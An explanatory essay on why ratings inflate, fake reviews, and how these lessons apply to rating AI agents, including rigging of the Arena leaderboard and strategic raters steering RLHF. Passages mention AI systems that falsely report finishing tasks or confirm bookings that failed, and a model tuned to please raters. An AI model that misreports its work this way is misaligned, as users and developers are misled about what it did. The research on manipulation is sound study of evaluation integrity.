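Many customers rate online sellers more generously than they feel, even though most gain no money from a false rating. On eBay, the median seller has 100% positive ratings, and a seller with 98% is in the bottom tenth. Nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 earned the driver five stars. High scores alone don't prove that customers are overrating, because most may be satisfied. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) therefore looked at how ratings change over time.

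Filippas and colleagues studied a site where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) identifies it as Upwork. After each job, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including skill and communication, and the site combines these scores into one public rating. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% at the start of 2007 to 85% in 2016. (Filippas and colleagues describe this as a rise over six years, although their data cover more than nine.) The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and almost half of that increase came in 2007.

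Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces: a rival labour site, a home-sharing site, a site for renting durable goods and a service that sends customers a nearby provider. Ratings may have risen because service improved, for example if good workers joined, bad ones left, or a better search tool matched employers with more suitable people. *Rating inflation* is the part of a rise that does not come from greater satisfaction. To measure it, Filippas and colleagues needed a second sign of satisfaction that was less prone to inflation, and they had two for the labour site.

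### Private answers and written comments

For the first, the site asked employers whether they would hire the same worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers.

| Private answer | Share of employers | Of these, gave four or more stars in public | Of these, gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | almost 100% | 95.7% |
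| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

About half of the employers who would probably or definitely not rehire the worker gave four or more stars in public. Hardly any employers gave a low public rating to a worker they would rehire. Some of those who gave high ratings may have thought the work was decent but still wanted to try someone else, so not every mismatch is a false rating.

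The trend is stronger evidence. From June 2014, the private question was how likely employers were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose, so employers were giving more stars even as they became less satisfied. By the end, the two scores had moved 3.5 percentage points apart, relative to where each had started.

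The private scores covered only a few months, but employers had written comments throughout the site's history. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on comments from an early period to predict the star rating from the comment. The model learned how many stars employers gave for particular words at that time, so the researchers could use it to estimate what rating each later comment would have received by the old standards.

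The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over the comparison period, but the average prediction reached only 4.25. Happier comments accounted for 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase, and the remaining 67.7% was inflation. A simpler check also showed inflation, as employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

Comments can inflate too. One employer described a worker's program as the most impressive in the history of software development. If employers now praise work of the same quality more highly than they used to, the predictions are too high and the true share of inflation is above 67.7%.

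The estimated share of the rise due to inflation has changed between versions of the study. It was "at least 35-45%" in *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017) and more than half in the 2019 draft of *Reputation Inflation*. In the published article (2022), Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of" the rise to inflation. The share is substantial in every version, but its exact size depends on the method. The researchers measured inflation in only one of the five marketplaces, so the other four may have had more or less.

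### The cost of giving a bad rating

Filippas and colleagues trace inflation to the harm that a bad rating does. A worker with a low score finds it harder to get hired, and the employer who gave the score bears part of that cost. The employer may feel guilty, or the worker may complain or refuse further jobs. On the other side is whatever satisfaction the employer gets from telling the truth. In their model, an employer who receives bad work gives it a good rating if

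*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*,

where *b* is the value the employer puts on honesty, Δ*w* is the pay the worker loses by getting a bad rating instead of a good one, and *c* is the share of that loss that the employer feels.

The figures from the booking market illustrate this. Suppose that human workers make the bookings, that a successful booking is worth $100, and that employers pay each worker the expected value of their work given their last rating. If all employers are honest, a worker earns about $88 after a good rating and $64 after a bad one, so a bad rating costs the worker $24. Now suppose that honesty is worth $5 to every employer, and that *c*, the share of the worker's loss that an employer feels, is spread evenly across employers from 0 to 0.5. Employers who feel more than about a fifth of the loss will hide a failed booking, so only 41% of disappointed employers remain honest.

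Because some disappointed employers give good ratings out of kindness, the workers with good ratings include some who did bad work, and employers pay well-rated workers a little less. A bad rating then costs a worker less, so a few employers go back to rating honestly. The market settles when about 46% of disappointed employers report "bad". Good ratings make up 93% of the total instead of 84%, although nobody's work has improved.

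Inflated ratings still contain information, but employers need more of them. To have an 80% chance of telling apart two workers who succeed 90% and 85% of the time, an employer would need about 680 honest ratings of each, or about 1,600 inflated ones. Larger differences take far fewer ratings to detect. *Learning from Online Ratings*, which fits a model of buyers' learning to eBay's records, puts the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type above 95% after 25 transactions. Buyers can therefore identify a really bad seller even in a marketplace full of near-perfect scores.

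Because the model has only two grades, it explains why ratings are too high but not why they keep rising for years. In the model, a "bad" report always means bad work, because no satisfied employer writes one. With five stars, the meaning of a middling score can change. In early 2007 the average was 3.74, so four stars was better than average. By 2016 the average was 4.85, and four stars marked a worker as poor. An employer who wanted to express mild disappointment without doing much harm had to give more stars than before, which pushed the average up again.

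Filippas and colleagues used a change to the site to test whether employers were trying to avoid harming workers. In March 2015, the site announced that it would start showing workers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new scores, so workers couldn't tell who had given which. If employers had feared only an angry worker, they would have had no reason to change their private scores. But the scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by only about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, but it was still growing more than a year later.

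Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers don't want to damage a worker's prospects, even anonymously. They also mention the possibility that workers began asking for good private scores once those scores affected their chances of being hired.

Sympathy for the person being rated can't be the whole explanation, because ratings of wine have risen too. Filippas and colleagues expected little inflation in ratings of products, which have no feelings and can't retaliate. In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) examined about 5.4 million English-language reviews on Vivino, a wine marketplace where many members simply keep tasting notes. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, but the ratings predicted from the review text stayed flat. Reviewers with many followers, who might be expected to guard their reputation for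 accuracy, inflated their ratings as much as everyone else.

This evidence is weaker than that from the labour site. Many tasting notes describe a flavour or a meal and reveal little about how much the writer enjoyed the wine. Janssen and Ribar also collected at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so wines with thousands of reviews contributed few early ones. Popular wines tend to score higher, so a growing share of them in the sample could explain some of the rise. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that people will rate a thing frankly just because it isn't a person. Vivino members can see each other's scores and may adjust their own to fit what seems normal.

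### Missing ratings and fear of revenge

Ratings can also be too high even when everyone who leaves one is honest. Filippas and colleagues cite a 2015 study of eBay by Nosko and Tadelis, which found that dissatisfied buyers often leave no rating. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) cites other work showing that people with middling experiences are less likely to write a review than people with very good or very bad ones. According to Holtz and Fradkin, 69% of Airbnb guests review their host. Guests who don't leave a review tend to be less happy than those who do.

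Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all sales instead of by all ratings, so that missing ratings lower the score. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive only positive ratings, but one receives 80 and the other 50. The usual measure gives both a perfect score, while the alternative gives them 80% and 50%. The lower score would be unfair if the second seller's customers were simply busier, so the comparison works best between sellers with similar customers.

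The tendency of unhappy customers to leave no rating explains high ratings more easily than rising ones. For this to make ratings rise, unhappy customers would have to become less likely to leave a rating over time. Missing ratings could also cause less distortion on the labour site, where 81.8% of employers left a rating.

Some customers stay silent or exaggerate because they fear revenge. On many sites, the seller also rates the buyer. If each side can see the other's rating as soon as it appears, a guest who criticises a host risks a bad review in return, which may lead other hosts to turn the guest away. A guest can also post a glowing review first in the hope of getting one back. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels analysed this kind of reciprocal rating in a 2013 paper.

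eBay dealt with the problem in 2008 by no longer letting sellers give buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) could measure the effect because eBay also collected a second set of ratings, which it published only as averages, so sellers could not trace a low score to a particular buyer. After the change, sellers who had previously had poor scores tended to get better ones, although they still lagged behind other sellers. Buyers became more satisfied and the ratings more informative. Revenge had been protecting bad sellers, and some of them improved once it was gone.

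### Repairs that platforms have tested

A site where both sides rate each other can hide each review until both are in or the review period ends. Airbnb introduced this in 2014 and tested it in a large randomised experiment. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that people reviewed more often, partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written, and that they retaliated less and gave lower ratings.

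The change affected what people wrote more than it affected the average star rating. According to Holtz and Fradkin, guests wrote reviews containing negative text 12% more often, and hosts 17% more often. Guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings because they could no longer use them to punish a critical host, but their average rating fell by only 0.25%. Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the change helped guests avoid bad hosts.

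The labour site had hidden reviews in this way from the beginning, and its ratings still inflated. Hiding reviews protects raters from a bad review in return, but it doesn't stop them from inflating a score because they feel sorry for the worker. Private feedback addresses both problems as long as it has no consequences. Once the labour site published the private averages, they started to inflate as well. A platform can still use private scores internally, for example to find and help struggling sellers, as long as raters do not expect anyone to lose a job because of those scores.

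Changing the words on the rating form is an easier fix. Few people will describe ordinary work as the best they have ever received, even if they would readily give it five stars. Garg and Johari tested this on an online labour market by adding a question to the feedback form and randomly varying the possible answers. Scales that described each level in words, with several grades of praise, produced less inflated and more informative ratings than numeric scales did. The benefit may fade, though. Filippas and colleagues expect that new questions or a higher top grade will only delay inflation, since raters can learn that "very good" is now taken as criticism.

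Forcing raters to spread out their scores would prevent this drift. The US Army lets senior officers place no more than half of the officers they evaluate in the top category. But a guest who stays in two homes a year gives too few ratings to spread out, so platforms would have to adjust the scores afterwards. Holtz and Fradkin suggest showing how a seller's rating compares with everyone else's. A newcomer would then at least know that 4.6 is a poor score, but still couldn't distinguish between sellers who all have five stars.

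Platforms can also pay people to write reviews they would otherwise not write. Between 2014 and 2016, Airbnb randomly divided listings that had no reviews into two groups. If guests had not written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb offered those in one group a $25 coupon for writing one and sent those in the other a plain reminder. Fradkin and Holtz found that the coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review by 53%. The additional reviews were less favourable, and Holtz and Fradkin report that the share with five stars fell by eight percentage points. This is good evidence that hosts' ratings had been inflated because less satisfied guests were less likely to write reviews.

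The extra honesty did not improve the market. An additional review brought a host 9.1% more bookings over the next 120 days, but for fewer nights each, so total revenue did not measurably change. Later guests were no better matched with their hosts, judging by their complaints, reviews and continued use of Airbnb. Fradkin and Holtz give two reasons. First, most listings would soon have received a review anyway, and the coupon brought the median first review forward by only six days. Second, Airbnb showed no average rating until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star, which hid most of the effect of one frank review. The same coupon might do more for sellers who seldom get reviews, or on a site that shows each score separately.

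A coupon rewards any review equally, so it does nothing to counter inflation caused by sympathy. A payment that depends on the answer could, but if ratings are already inflated, it can reward dishonesty instead. In the inflated booking market, where 46% of disappointed employers report "bad", an employer with a failed booking expects another employer of the same worker to report "good" with probability 0.83. The original peer prediction rule assumes that the other employers are honest, so it would pay this employer about 7 cents more for a false "good" than for a truthful "bad". Raters who began inflating their ratings out of kindness would then also have a financial reason to continue.

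The multi-task rule, which subtracts agreement between ratings of different workers, does better. Inflation makes "good" more common for every worker, so agreeing on it earns less. The disappointed employer gains an average of 9 cents by reporting "bad" and loses 9 cents by reporting "good", compared with 20 cents each way if everyone else were honest. But these sums are tiny compared with the employer's sympathy. For the most soft-hearted employers in the example, reluctance to give a bad rating outweighs the value they place on honesty by about $6, so the platform would have to multiply the payments by more than 30. As more employers became honest, a smaller multiple would be enough.

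### Which causes carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent loses no income when it gets a bad rating, and a thumbs-down in a chat window usually goes to the developer instead of a public profile. In the model of Filippas and colleagues, both facts give users less reason to inflate a rating. A user who feels none of the harm from a bad rating will rate honestly with even a slight preference for telling the truth. Ratings of agents should therefore inflate less than ratings of drivers or freelancers.

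Sympathy could still raise agents' ratings in some settings. In a marketplace where small companies sell agents, a user may know that a person's livelihood depends on the score. If an agent apologises for its mistakes and then asks for a rating, some users may feel that a low score would be rude. A developer could measure this by having the agent request the rating in a random half of its conversations and sending users in the other half a plain form from the company. If users give higher ratings for the same quality of work when the agent asks, politeness explains the difference.

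Retaliation should also matter less with AI agents, which do not normally publish ratings of their users. But some remember earlier conversations, so a user may worry that a complaint will lead to worse service. The developer can prevent this by keeping ratings out of the agent's memory and telling users so.

Habit and imitation can push ratings up even when users feel neither sympathy nor fear. If users can see that most agents have 4.8 stars, they may take 4.8 as the normal score for a satisfactory job, as wine drinkers may have done on Vivino. A developer who collects ratings privately avoids showing users such a norm, though they may have already learned one from Uber or Airbnb.

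Unhappy buyers on eBay tend to say nothing, but with AI agents the silent users may be the satisfied ones. In the conversations with AI models that the Qwen Team analysed, expressions of disapproval outnumbered approval by almost six to one. People who are still working with a model have a reason to point out its mistakes, whereas a buyer who has already received a disappointing parcel may just want to forget it. A booking agent could produce either pattern, depending on whether users are asked while the agent is working or after the trip. Assuming that silent users are unhappy, as Nosko and Tadelis's measure does, could therefore make the ratings less accurate. It would be safer to pay a random sample of silent users to respond and compare their ratings with those of users who rated voluntarily.

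Developers can also measure inflation in a way that marketplaces can't. Filippas and colleagues compare their problem with that of economists who track the price of a fixed basket of goods. A marketplace has no such basket, because no worker does exactly the same job in the same way year after year. A developer can keep an old version of an agent unchanged and give it a small, random share of users' errands. Suppose this version averages 4.2 stars in January and 4.4 in December, while the version most people use in December averages 4.6. Half of the apparent improvement from 4.2 to 4.6 is then inflation.

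The old version's score might also fall, if users get used to better agents and become harder to please. That would mean the current agent has improved by more than its ratings suggest. Either way, the comparison is valid only if users and errands stay similar throughout the year and the old version still works with airlines' current websites.

A developer choosing between two agents can avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning users to them over the same period, so that any change in standards affects both. Inflation then mainly makes small differences harder to detect, but it does more damage to training. If 54% of disappointed users write "good", as in the booking example, the agent gets the same reward for those failures as for its successes, and collecting more such ratings doesn't change that share.

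## What happens when raters have a stake in the result?

Employers who inflate a freelancer's rating out of kindness gain little by it. Other raters have more at stake because they want their report to lead to a particular decision. A company's staff may want their own AI agent promoted and a rival's marked down. A travel clerk may want a booking agent withdrawn because it threatens the clerk's job. A frequent flyer may call a good booking "bad", hoping that training will make the agent choose the airlines the flyer prefers.

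Truthful mechanisms mostly don't account for such motives. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, say they know of no peer prediction model that handles interests from outside the payment scheme. They study an easier problem, in which experts forecast an event, someone acts on the forecasts, and everyone later learns whether the event happened. The experts' interests cause problems even there. The Indian business owners distorted their reports when grants depended on them, which suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

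### How much honesty has to pay

A rater with a stake in the decision will still report honestly if

*K* × *g* > *p* × *S*,

where

- *g* is how much more honesty earns than lying when the payment rule's unit is one dollar;
- *K* is the scale, the number by which the developer multiplies every payment;
- *p* is the rater's influence, meaning how much a false report raises the chance of the decision the rater wants;
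- *S* is the stake, meaning what that decision is worth to the rater.

The left side is the pay that a liar gives up, and the right side is what the lie is worth on average. In the booking market, *g* is 0.116 under the original peer prediction rule. Suppose first place in a ranking is worth $1 million to a company, and one false report has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning it. The false report is then worth $10 on average, so the scale must be at least 10 / 0.116, or about $86.

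At that scale, the cheapest version of the rule that never charges anyone pays about $20 when two users both report "good", $63 when both report "bad" and nothing when they disagree. Honest users would receive about $18 each on average. The developer can't tell which raters have a stake, so it has to pay everyone at this rate, and 1,000 ratings would cost more than $18,000. (These payments also give users a strong reason to agree to write "bad".)

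Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, deterring false criticism takes a larger scale than deterring false praise. For each dollar of scale, a disappointed user gives up about 40 cents by writing "good", so a scale of $25 outweighs a $10 benefit from lying. A satisfied user gives up only 8 cents per dollar by writing "bad", because praise is so common that agreeing on it earns little. Deterring a user who would gain $10 by falsely criticizing a rival's agent would take a scale of about $130.

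The developer can also reduce each rater's influence by collecting more ratings. Suppose a decision follows the average rating, and one rater would gain $10,000 if the average moved from all "bad" to all "good". With 100 raters, that person's report is worth $100 to them, and the payments under the original rule must average about $185 per rater. With 10,000 raters, the report is worth $1 and the payments must average $1.85. The total is about $18,500 either way. But as Wüthrich and colleagues point out, spreading a fixed budget over more people gives each of them less reason to work for a good answer.

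Someone who gives a percentage instead of "good" or "bad" can also exaggerate slightly. Under the quadratic rule with scale *K*, overstating a forecast by *d* costs the forecaster 2*Kd*². If the chance of the desired decision rises in step with the forecast, a forecaster with a stake of *S* gains *S* × *d* from the overstatement, which exceeds the cost when *d* is small. The most profitable overstatement is *d* = *S* / (4*K*). With a stake of $10 and a scale of $86, a forecaster who believes that 84% of bookings succeed would say 87%.

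Doubling the scale halves this distortion but doesn't remove it. Wüthrich and colleagues prove more generally that if a decision depends at all on what the forecasters believe, no finite budget can rule out manipulation by forecasters with a stake in it. In the worst case, the decision is off by at least an amount proportional to the total stake divided by the budget. Bribes are easier to deal with, because a large enough budget can make a bribe cost more than the decision is worth to the person offering it.

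### Sellers who buy and fake reviews

Hotels have a stake in their own reviews and in their neighbours'. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared two travel sites to estimate how many reviews hotels fake. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through Expedia in the past six months. The researchers expected independent hotels with small owners to fake the most reviews, because they gain more from faking and have less to lose than large chains.

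The average hotel in the study had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, including 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two. Using the Expedia reviews as a baseline, Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These estimates assume that the users of the two sites don't differ in how much they like independent hotels or the hotels next to them. The estimates compare types of hotel, so they leave out any faking that all hotels do equally.

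*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examined the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the site's restaurant reviews. It used them as a stand-in for fakes, although a filter can miss fake reviews and remove real ones. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious reviews, and chains were less likely to. Restaurants received a larger number of unfavourable suspicious reviews when they faced more competition.

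Requiring a purchase makes faking more expensive, but sellers can refund the purchase. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On a typical day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, which averaged 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. Sellers asked reviewers to buy the product, wait about ten days and post a five-star review, and then refunded the full price. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

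He and colleagues followed roughly 1,500 of these products. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, the weekly average rating rose by about a tenth of a star, and average sales rose from 16 to 20 units a week. When the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings and sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, so many later buyers had probably been misled. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. The "verified purchase" label did almost nothing to separate the deleted reviews from the rest, since it appeared on 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of those that Amazon left up.

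The median product in the study cost $24, which is roughly what a reviewer gained from a false report. If raters in the booking market had the same offer, the developer would have to pay an average of about $44 per rating for honesty, and the seller could respond by offering more.

He and colleagues also calculate when a fake review pays for itself. The seller of a $25 product needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of one review if the product costs $15 to make, and 8.1 if it costs $20. Buying reviews is therefore more attractive to sellers who save money on quality. If an agent's errand cost only a tenth of its price to run, one extra sale would pay for about three fake reviews, assuming the same fees and taxes. A marketplace for agents should still require a real, paid errand behind every rating to keep out people who have never used the agent, although this won't stop a company that is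 willing to pay for staged errands.

### Gaming a public leaderboard

The best-known ranking of AI models by user votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that one will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that by October 2026 the site was also ranking agents.

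Arena's voters receive no payment for honesty, so the scale *K* is zero and any stake favours lying. Arena relies on hiding the models' names, but a voter can get around this by recognising a model from its reply. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified the model behind a reply with more than 95% accuracy. In their simulation, a model ranked 129th needed 126 false votes to rise one place and 1,246 to rise fifty.

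Those figures count only votes in contests where the model appears, which are about 1% of the total, so someone voting on the live site would have to go through thousands of other contests to cast them. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a cheat can also use votes in those other contests, because the Bradley–Terry model links all the scores. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred false votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

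Neither team interfered with the live rankings, so their results don't establish that anyone has rigged them. When Min and colleagues warned Arena in September 2024, it already limited how fast one person could vote and used software to look for bots and suspicious voters. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to add more defences, which they estimate make an attack substantially more expensive. Paying voters to be honest would be a poor substitute for these defences. If a better rank were worth $1 million to a company and took 1,000 votes, each vote would be worth $1,000, and the peer prediction rule would need a scale of about $8,600.

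A company can gain an advantage even when every voter is honest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can publish only the best-scoring one, and that score partly reflects luck. If 27 equally good versions each took part in 1,000 contests against evenly matched opponents, chance alone would put the highest score about 22 points above its true value. That is equivalent to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%.

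Singh and colleagues illustrated the effect with simulated boosts of more than 100 points. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real boost is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. Arena's estimate is more plausible for the effect of luck alone, since luck changes a score little after 3,000 votes. But private testing also helps a company find the version that voters like most. Arena considers this a good thing, and it is, as long as voters like what is useful to them.

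The version of Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard was not the one people could download, but an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to human raters. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version to the ranking separately.

Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies receive more of the voters' data, which they can use for training. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In their experiment, training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test. Arena pointed out that the test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Some of the critics also had a stake, because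 they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their concerns arose from submitting Cohere's models.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, though it does publish a list of the models it has retired, another subject of their criticism. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still let companies test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version. If a company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck, but Arena can't use them to detect whether a company has tailored a model to voters' tastes, because the new voters have the same tastes.

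The operator now has a large stake as well. Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, and it comes from an evaluation service whose customers include the companies that Arena ranks. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has a commercial reason to please its customers, but also a reason to be strict, since nobody would pay for a ranking that had lost its credibility. It has added an alignment ranking that covers, among other things, whether a model falsely claims to have finished a task, which a voter who sees only a confident closing message could easily miss.

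### Raters who want to steer the training

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of results, and the developer uses their choices to learn a reward that the AI system is then trained to increase. Raters who will use the system later have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, adapted here to flights. The first rater cares only about a low price, and the second only about comfort. The agent can book either of two flights.

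| | Score for price | Score for comfort | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Flight B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the agent learns to book flight A, which has the higher total. But the first rater can pretend to dislike comfort as much as they like low prices, by always choosing the more cramped of two equally cheap flights. Flight A then appears to be worth nothing to that rater, because the pretended dislike of its comfort cancels out the value of its low price. The learned totals become 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B, so the agent books B. Compared with flight A, the first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50.

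Having more raters doesn't always solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody else. For example, someone who wants the agent to favour one airline could claim to care intensely about blue seats, which only that airline has. The other raters don't care about seat colour, so their choices do little to counteract the claim. Limiting the weight of any one person's choices would reduce the damage.

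One remedy is to charge raters for the harm their reports do to others, which economists call a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. In the flight example, the first rater would pay 0.50 for a change worth only 0.25 to them, so they would do better to report honestly. Several research teams have adapted such payments to RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues think these payments are often impractical, and few users would agree to pay to give feedback.

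Without payments, full protection against strategic raters can greatly reduce the value of the resulting policy. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, provide only 1/*k* of the total value that the best policy would, or 1% with 100 raters. Typical results could be much better. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. It implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater's wishes or choose between two options fixed in advance, and either can be terrible for most raters.

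Their alternative uses medians instead of averages, which gives up a little protection to avoid most of this loss. Suppose five users tell an agent how much it should spend on a hotel room, and their honest answers are $80, $90, $100, $120 and $150. The average is $108, but the last user can raise it to their preferred $150 by claiming to want a $360 room. The median stays at $100 however much that user exaggerates.

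The full method, called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, applies this idea to training:

1. The developer estimates from each rater's choices how much that rater cares about each feature, such as price or comfort, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median across raters, allowing for the uncertainty.
3. The developer picks the policy that does best under the least favourable values within that range.

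Raters can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imperfect. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The quality guarantee also requires a lot of data. Part of the possible shortfall in quality grows with the number of raters, even if they all want the same thing. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing.

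The proof also assumes that the agent can combine features freely, and so could offer any level of comfort at any price. Real flights seldom allow this, and the two in the example don't. The proof further assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of features the developer already knows.

Taking the median can also make the agent ignore a minority's needs. If 10% of travellers need step-free access and the rest don't care about it, the median weight on it is zero, while the average is a tenth of the weight those 10% give it. The developer could make step-free access a fixed requirement for travellers who ask for it, but only after learning that some need it.

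Raters have less room to exaggerate when they are asked to judge outcomes instead of state preferences. An audit can expose a false report that a booking failed, but nobody can check how much a traveller values legroom.

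## Do honest users know how well the agent did?

A user with nothing to gain from lying can still be wrong, and paying for honesty doesn't correct a sincere mistake.

Suppose one agent completes 85% of its bookings and tells users about every failure. Another completes only 80% but confirms every booking, because its software can't detect when an airline drops a reservation. If only a quarter of the users with dropped reservations find out before they rate the agent, honest ratings will be 85% good for the better agent and 95% good for the worse one. A developer who relied on these ratings would choose the worse agent, and collecting more of them would only increase the developer's confidence in that choice.

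Honest users misjudge agents partly because they don't see some failures. They also rate agents before the consequences arrive, and they can't see what would have happened without the agent. Some hand over tasks whose results they couldn't judge even with the finished work in front of them.

### Programmers who felt faster than they were

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools sped up experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

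| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimates after the study | 20% less |
| Forecasts by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Becker and colleagues offered the economists and machine learning experts at least $50 each for a perfect forecast, and less the further the forecast was from the result. The experts still lacked the knowledge to forecast accurately, even though they were paid for accuracy.

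Tasks that the programmers expected to take longer generally did (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), and the measured slowdown is based on times they recorded themselves after each task. They went wrong when they had to compare those times with how long the same task would have taken under the other condition (with or without AI), which they never saw. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Some said that AI made the work easier, which may have made it seem faster.

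The result applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew the projects well. Becker and colleagues expect that AI could have helped much more on small new projects. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

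The slowdown finding is also out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The margins of error for both groups include zero (METR, 2026), but the true gain was probably larger than estimated. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason.

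METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used AI to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without it.

Programmers who feel faster today may therefore be right. But the people in the first trial felt faster too, so the feeling is poor evidence of actual speed.

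### Comparisons that nobody can see

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answer to how much more *value* they produced was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had designed two of the value questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

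Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but might not have built it at all without AI. In that case, it would be a mistake to say that AI saved the researcher most of a week. Users of a booking agent can make the same mistake if they count the hours it spent comparing 40 hotels as time saved, when they would have looked at only three.

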